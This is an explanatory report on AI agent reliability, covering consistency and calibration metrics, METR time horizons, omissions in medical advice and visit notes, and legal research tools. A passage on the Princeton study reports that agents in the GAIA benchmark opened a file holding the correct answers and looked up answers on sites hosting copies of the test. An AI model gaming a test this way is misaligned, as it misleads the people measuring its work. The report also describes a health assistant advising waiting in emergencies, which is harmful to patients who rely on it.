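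Checks are less reliable when the same cause can produce errors in both the answer and the check. For example, two answers may match because both rest on the same misread clause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying the reliabilities of the parts.

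The formula also assumes that mistakes are never repaired. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, the rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of getting through 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Agents can often recover when a web page fails to load, because they get an error message. An agent that skips a contract gets no such message, so r is probably much lower for omissions.

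### At least once, or every time

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do, are easy to calculate for independent attempts with a success rate of p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 0.99999999, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.43. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^8 suits an airline whose assistant gets the same refund question from eight customers.

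Benchmarks average over many tasks, which can hide a large difference in how consistently assistants perform each task. For example, an assistant that always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same expected score as one with a 90% chance of success on every task.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Assistant B | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

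B scores higher on pass@8, but A is easier to work with. A company can find out which tasks A fails on and give those to a person, whereas B can fail on any task on any day.

### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) set out to measure such differences. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

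| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing has changed? | outcomes, types of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | tool failures, new data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
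| Safety | How much harm does it do when it goes wrong? | broken rules, severity |

For outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times, takes the success rate p, and computes

C = (2p − 1)²

The agent's consistency score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A success rate of 0.9 on a task gives 0.8² = 0.64, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five gets 0.04. A success rate of 0 gives 1 because the agent always fails, so an assistant that leaves out the same three contracts every time also counts as perfectly consistent.

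With only five runs, the formula produces scores that are slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but chance streaks raise its average to 0.2.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from the paper, a coding agent is 90% confident that certain changes contain bugs but is right only 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocks those changes will delay a lot of good work. To compute a calibration score, the researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

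Discrimination is the chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An assistant can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. Suppose it reads 100 leases for a lawyer, gets 70 right, and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the lawyer can't tell which 30 to check.

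The Brier score combines both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The assistant that always says 70% scores 0.79. An assistant that says 95% for the 70 leases it gets right and 30% for the others scores 0.97.

The team's overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly.

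### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or code, and each has a short, exact answer. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. An agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should, so canceling only one of two bookings that a customer wanted canceled counts as a failure. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

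Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of the instructions, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of hurried users. In further runs, they made tools fail or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which leaves the server effects described earlier as the main source of variation.

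Older models often claimed high confidence on tasks they had failed. Recent models, especially Claude models, stated confidence closer to their real success rates, but all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

Consistency barely improved. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the cost of a task varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

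Discrimination didn't improve much either. On GAIA, it stagnated, and it fell in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it rose from a low base, but for most models, removing the answers they were least confident about did not make the rest more accurate. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, lists discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of its tasks, scored only 0.54.

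Most agents coped well with failing tools, but the test was fairly mild. According to the paper's outline of the code, a fifth of calls hit a fault, but retries fixed most of these, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that slightly misreads a question can start an entirely different web search. An airline system, by contrast, allows only a few valid actions.

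Overall, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. As of November 25, 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models and had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds for the best current agents.

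### Would a better model be enough?

Rabanser's team argues that current agents are far from perfect, and that until this changes, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, like assistants A and B. The team accepts that a model that never fails would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence every time.

The formula for consistency implies that an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Very high accuracy therefore guarantees consistency, but the guarantee is weak at 80%, the highest rate in this test. Discrimination has no such minimum, since even an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks may be unable to identify which one it failed.

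Capability also seems to help reliability more than the Princeton paper's emphasis implies. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate. Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the reliability scale is compressed. For example, an agent that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75. Measured as the distance from a perfect score, unreliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a drop of more than half, while the failure rate falls by about three quarters.

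In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. They note that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The essay also reports outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but those figures came from a faulty formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. The corrected formula gives scores from 55% to 87%.

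Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. Each of the 26 tasks in τ-bench accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The team used only one software set-up per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. It also had to close several loopholes in GAIA. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, and many had looked up the answers on websites that host copies of the test. Neither benchmark requires a long report or an exhaustive list, so the scores don't show how often an agent would leave out different contracts on different days.

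### Half the time is a low bar

Another popular measure is the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

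When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

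This is fast progress, but an agent that fails half the time is of little use for work that must almost always succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate is 50%, but its pass^8 is only about 34%.

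METR also calculates 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's as 25 minutes when the model came out. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. If the ratio between the two horizons is now somewhere between GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.6's, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly two to five hours.

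METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But its type of curve gives a rough idea. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a β of about 0.81, which gives the last two rows of this table:

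| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows could be far off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Cutting a task from 25 minutes to 9 may therefore hardly raise the success rate.

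The table can also be read more optimistically, because METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 280 times its 99% horizon, or roughly eight doublings. If the curve and the trend both hold, with each doubling taking 3.6 months, models would need about two and a half years to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time.

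The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

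METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they have clear instructions and most are scored automatically. Its November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

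Evidence from real work points the same way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models some of its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

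Success also depends on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% figure would be a poor guide for someone who needs agents for only one of these kinds of task.

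Time horizons are also less useful to the lawyer because METR doesn't count repetition toward a task's length. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats searching a huge amount of text for a few details the same way. Checking a thousand contracts for one clause would take a person weeks, but METR wouldn't count it as a long task. Whether the assistant finds all twelve depends much more on its success rate per contract than on its time horizon.

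### When nobody checks the output

How reliable an assistant has to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser's team distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. Programmers still use coding assistants that often make mistakes, because they can reject bad suggestions. When an assistant issues refunds on its own, nobody checks them first. In the team's view, an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. Review only helps if the reviewer notices the errors, and omissions are harder to notice than incorrect statements.

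Rabanser and colleagues say that accuracy in high-stakes, unsupervised work would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. At those levels, an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail between once a day and once every 100 days, compared with 100 times a day at 90%. They recommend that companies set minimum reliability scores for moving an agent from a trial to real use, as aviation does with certification.

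Setting a minimum score requires deciding what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Nine contracts out of twelve might be good enough for a first look at a company, but not for a list that the buyer will rely on.

Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. People then review only some of the cases, but this requires good discrimination. Suppose an assistant would get 900 of 1,000 requests right, and it passes the 200 it is least confident about to a person. With perfect discrimination, all 100 failures are among those 200, and the other 800 answers are correct. With no discrimination, only about 20 of the failures are among them, and the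 other 800 answers still contain about 80 errors. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests had a discrimination score of 0.54, so it would be much closer to the second case.

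## Missed recommendations and missing facts in medicine

In medicine, a person usually reviews what an assistant produces before it affects anyone. An AI may suggest a treatment or draft a visit note, but a doctor decides on the treatment and signs the note. This review protects the patient only if the doctor notices what the AI left out, which is hard for a doctor who asked for advice because they weren't sure what to do.

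### Harm from missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm that could result if a doctor carried out an AI system's advice exactly as written. The NOHARM benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology, dermatology and neurology. The cases come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. The team also made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

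For each case, the researchers used eight language models to generate both good and bad options for what a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood count or starting prednisone. Physicians then merged the duplicates and checked that each option was plausible. This left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, most of them specialists, rated each option without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

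The ratings cover harm from both inappropriate recommendations and missing ones. For a simple urinary tract infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic, and telling the patient which symptoms mean they should return. Recommending opioids for the pain would be inappropriate, and so an error of commission, while leaving out the warning signs would be an error of omission. As with HealthBench's rubrics, the score depends on a list that experts approved, but here every item also has a rating for how much harm it could do.

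The latest version, from 2026, reports on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. In earlier versions, which tested 31 models, the maximum was 22.2%, and omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors.

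The 24.6% is the worst system's result, not a typical rate. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system cut that risk by a third, and the best by more than nine tenths. The figures also apply only if the doctor does everything the system recommends and nothing else. A real doctor would order some of the missing tests without being told.

### Does the scoring favor omissions?

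Some of the imbalance comes from how the benchmark counts errors. A system makes an error of commission only if it recommends a harmful action on the list, but it can make an error of omission just by leaving out an appropriate one. If a case has eight appropriate actions and a system recommends only five of them, it makes no errors of commission but three of omission, unless some of the eight are interchangeable.

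The benchmark probably doesn't score a harmful recommendation that isn't on its list, and it can count bad advice to wait as an omission. If a system tells a patient with a dangerous infection to come back in a week, the benchmark may record only that the system failed to recommend urgent care. Wu and colleagues also list their strict automatic grader as a limitation, and such a grader may not give credit for an action that is loosely worded.

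In the earlier version, the instructions given to the models added to the effect. The team averaged each model's results over two prompts, one of which included an instruction to give no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary.

These features can't fully explain the high share of omissions. It was even higher in the latest version, which included tests without such a limit. An omission counts as severe only if all the raters thought that leaving out the action could do severe harm, so a system can't get a bad result just by skipping routine advice. Systems also lose nothing for choosing one of several equivalent antibiotics or scans. The exact share depends on the design, but missing advice is probably the bigger danger in cases like these.

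In the earlier version, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint and fell for models that recommended too much or were too cautious. A prompt that encouraged more recommendations made GPT-5, which was fairly restrained, safer, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe.

### Specialized tools

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe harm, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also did better than four of the best general models, whichever prompt the researchers used. Changing irrelevant details made every system's advice worse, but the clinical tools' advice worsened less than the general models' did.

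A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. The general models had therefore been leaving out some advice they could give, so a doctor who uses one can probably get a fuller answer by asking for it.

It is still unclear whether specialized tools are better in general. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. The tools in NOHARM may also be better than the typical specialized tool. For an earlier version, the team contacted seven companies, and only two had a suitable programming interface and agreed to take part.

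The researchers also typed about a tenth of the cases into products by hand. Wherever they could compare a product with the programming interface, the product did worse. A doctor who uses the ordinary website might therefore get less complete advice than the benchmark suggests, although the two tests took place at slightly different times and the products may have changed in between.

A second model can catch some omissions. In the earlier version, one or two other models reviewed and revised the first model's advice. The odds of ranking in the top quarter for safety were 5.9 times as high for these teams as for a single model. Teams of models from different companies did best, which fits with the tendency of copies of the same model to make the same mistakes.

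### What doctors did with good advice

The earlier version of NOHARM compared the models with ten internal medicine physicians, who answered 30 of the cases without AI. The physicians scored lower than the best model on safety and lower than the average model on completeness.

The latest version adds a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians from across the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources only, conventional resources plus a chat window with GPT-5.4, and anything they liked, including AI.

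The plans were better under both conditions that allowed AI. Some physicians who were allowed to use AI didn't, and the gap was larger when the researchers compared those who used it with those who didn't. That comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed from the others.

Physicians with AI still scored lower than the leading models on their own. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with the model per case, and those who sent more messages didn't write better plans. The researchers also compared the model's suggestions with the physicians' plans in 222 interactions involving 72 physicians. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out, and physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. A plan that combined the good suggestions from both would have scored higher than either one.

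That combined plan is an upper limit. Like pass@8, it assumes that someone can pick out the good suggestions, but a doctor who accepted everything would also accept the bad ones. A doctor who leaves an action out of a plan also hasn't always rejected it. The doctor may have overlooked it in a long reply or thought it too obvious to write down. In the second case, the doctor would still take the action, and the score would underrate the doctor.

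### When the patient asks

A patient who asks an assistant directly is less likely to notice that urgent advice is missing. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, soon after its launch in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

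The assistant handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also didn't reliably show the number of a suicide crisis line, and was less likely to show it when users described a specific plan to harm themselves than in some lower-risk scenarios.

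Errors can be hard to classify. In the asthma case, the assistant both gave wrong advice and left out the one recommendation that mattered. The test covered only one version of the product, so later versions may do better or worse.

### What visit notes leave out

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. An omission in these notes is usually a missing fact, such as a symptom the patient mentioned. Several studies have counted omissions and invented details separately.

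In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), researchers played recordings of eight simulated consultations to seven commercial AI scribes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 draft notes from their own visits. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 mock consultations, using 18 set-ups.

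| | Omissions | Inventions | Omissions that were serious | Inventions that were serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 83.8% of errors | 7.8% of errors | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| Taylor and colleagues | in 18.0% of notes | in 11.5% of notes | 10.9% | 22.0% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1,712 sentences | 191 sentences | 16.7% | 44.0% |

The first two studies used severity scales that go up to 5, and the table counts a rating of 4 or more as serious. In the third, an error was serious if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

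In all three studies, an invention was more likely to be serious than an omission. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But omissions were much more common, so the notes in their study contained 286 serious omissions and 84 serious inventions. In Draper's study, omissions made up 60% of all serious errors. Taylor's physicians found serious omissions in about as many notes (seven) as serious inventions (nine).

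The rates that Asgari's team highlights, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, understate how much more common omissions were. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, which had far fewer sentences. The team also developed the software it tested, so independent studies deserve more weight on how often such errors occur.

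One note in Taylor's study left out the patient's mention of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physician rated this 4 out of 5. Unexplained weight loss with fatigue can be an early sign of cancer or diabetes. If the patient sees another doctor three months later, that doctor may treat the symptoms as new and wait before ordering tests, because nothing in the record shows how long they have lasted.

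Physicians can correct such a draft before signing it, and the severity ratings describe what could happen if they don't. The vendor supplied data for 960 notes from the same pilot, and physicians left 14.9% of them unedited. Some of those drafts probably needed no changes.

### Fewer omissions by a stricter count

A newer audit found a different mix of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. It and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those that seemed important enough, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Of the 5,898 possible errors they reviewed, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one surviving error. Only 23.1% of the surviving errors were omissions, while 29.3% were additions and 33.5% were facts that the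 note got wrong.

The number of confirmed errors depended heavily on how strict the review was. The same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. Two clinicians who checked some of the results agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw. They also judged all 13 rejected ones they saw to be real errors, so the 31.3% is probably too low by ordinary clinical standards.

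The share of errors that are omissions can therefore be misleading, because it also depends on how many errors of other kinds a study counts. The share of notes with an omission is more stable, at 15.4% in this audit and 18% in Taylor's study, even though the two used different products and methods.

The omissions were often important. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without mentioning allergies. One of the scribes also tended to omit the diagnosis. For example, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice that followed. That scribe's note format is probably the cause, because the other two made no errors of this kind.

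Format may affect other medical summaries too. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe wrote summaries of about the same length whether a consultation took five minutes or eleven. Longer summaries didn't have significantly fewer errors, however, and more specific instructions seem to help more than extra length. Asgari's team revised its prompt and, among other changes, told GPT-4 to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Serious omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised them to 47.

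### What counts as an omission

The studies also defined omissions differently. Draper's team counted any clinical detail from the conversation that was missing from the summary. Taylor's physicians counted only missing details that they would have written down themselves. Asgari's reviewers counted a missing sentence if it was clinically relevant. Leaving out a remark about poor sleep, for example, might count as an omission under the first definition but not the second.

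In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) graded the reasoning that models wrote out before answering questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient was likely to die. They counted an omission when the reasoning left out a fact from the record that was clinically important or relevant to the task, such as the patient's kidney failure. They counted incompleteness separately, for reasoning that broke off, was too vague or didn't justify the answer, for example by mentioning the kidney failure without explaining how it affects the prediction.

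| Share of answers with | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a hallucination | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| an omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

Hallucinations were more common than omissions for the three general models, the reverse of the pattern in most studies of visit notes. One likely reason is that a prediction depends on a limited number of facts, whereas a visit note has to serve any doctor who reads it later. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly to answer questions, had trouble extracting the relevant facts from long records.

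The grader was another model, OpenAI's o3. In a sample that a clinical expert checked, 97.8% of the omissions o3 flagged were real. That figure doesn't cover the omissions o3 failed to flag, which are the main weakness of such judges, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

Omissions can also be rare when the task has a fixed form. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera that recorded medication histories, including each drug's name, strength and dose. Of 2,160 pieces of information, the scribe got 36 wrong and left out 10. One of the 36 was an allergy to prawns, which it recorded as no known allergies. The study counts this as an error of commission, although it also leaves the allergy out of the record.

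### Summaries of long records

AI also summarizes records that have built up over days or years. A study at a Dutch academic hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. A physician wrote one summary in each pair and a language model wrote the other. The clinicians who rated them didn't know which was which.

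| | Physician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 95.5% | 85.3% |

The AI summaries lost as much in completeness as they gained in conciseness, so a hospital that looked only at the total would see no difference. The reviewers still trusted the AI summaries less often.

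In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used an AI tool to summarize patients' charts gave 147 sets of comments. Most of the feedback was positive, but when a summary was inaccurate, the physicians mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Invented facts could still be dangerous, as when one summary changed a patient's heart valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found both missing information and invented facts in summaries of 100 emergency visits, though the average error had a low potential for harm.

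Doctors leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged four omissions and one error each. Their best AI set-up made no serious omissions in 25 notes but left out 54 minor details, about two per note.

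## Incomplete work in law, news and finance

One missing rule can reverse a legal answer. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public ranking of AI models, includes a sample question about a Virginia trucking company that chose two refrigerated trailers at a manufacturer. A finance firm bought the trailers and leased them to the company for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. Four months after delivery, both cooling systems failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair them but then went bankrupt. The trucking company has stopped paying rent and wants to know whether it is allowed to.

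An answer could explain the warranty and the bankruptcy correctly and still seriously harm the client by omitting a Virginia rule on finance leases. Under that rule, a business that has accepted the goods must keep paying even if they break down. An answer that leaves this out might encourage the client to default on leases worth $264,000 in total. Vals AI argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it can seem sound while missing a critical point. The lawyer with nine of the twelve contracts has the same problem, since the buyer may learn about a missing contract only when a landlord cancels the lease.

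### What the Stanford study counted as incomplete

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2025, is the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, prepared 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Some were bar exam practice questions. Others covered points on which courts disagree, recent changes in the law, or basic facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. In spring 2024, the team pasted the questions into three products and graded the answers by hand.

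A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or was correct but didn't cite sources for its main claims.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% |

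For comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers because it searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, not cases or statutes.

The middle column doesn't measure omissions, because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if everything in it was true, even if it didn't fully address the question. A list of nine of the twelve relevant contracts, with a proper citation for each, would have counted as accurate. The 65% for Lexis+ AI may therefore include partial answers, and the study doesn't show how many.

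Some of the hallucinations were omissions. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a court case about it, but didn't mention that the court had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to the problem.

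These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, now promotes CoCounsel Legal and Westlaw Deep Research on its page *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis* (Ju). According to the same page, 41% of law firms used generative AI in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier. It is hard to tell how much the tools have improved since the test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that the few studies of legal AI measure different tasks, and that each covers particular products at one point in time.

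### Fifty states at once

LexisNexis and Westlaw also sell AI tools that survey the laws of all fifty states, a task similar to the lawyer's search for contracts. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state has a certain unemployment insurance rule. The reference answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build.

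| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but opposite weaknesses. One question was which states give people who earned too little in the standard period a second way to qualify for benefits. The government's list had 38 states. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, 15 of them on the list. Westlaw AI named 49, including 37 of the 38, but this nearly complete answer saves a lawyer very little work because 49 of the 50 states still have to be checked.

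The test put Westlaw AI at a disadvantage because the tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states the user asked about. When Afane and colleagues asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Splitting a survey into small batches may therefore be an easy way to improve Lexis+ AI's answers. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times, so its answers were consistent, but seven were wrong.

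The government lawyers had also missed many rules. STARA reported 181 that weren't in their survey, and the researchers checked each one and found that 135 were real. Many of these concerned whether a state can excuse people from repaying benefits they received by mistake. With these corrections, STARA's precision rises to 94% and its recall to 89%. The researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores this way, so only the figures in the table can be compared fairly.

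STARA itself missed some rules because it first filtered the statutes by keyword to save computing time. The filter sometimes removed rules with unusual wording before the model could process them.

### Most of the points, fewer than half the answers

The trailer question comes from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question has a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, with an average of 9.4 items. The agents could search the web and a database of court cases for up to three hours. An answer passed only if it met every item and its citations checked out.

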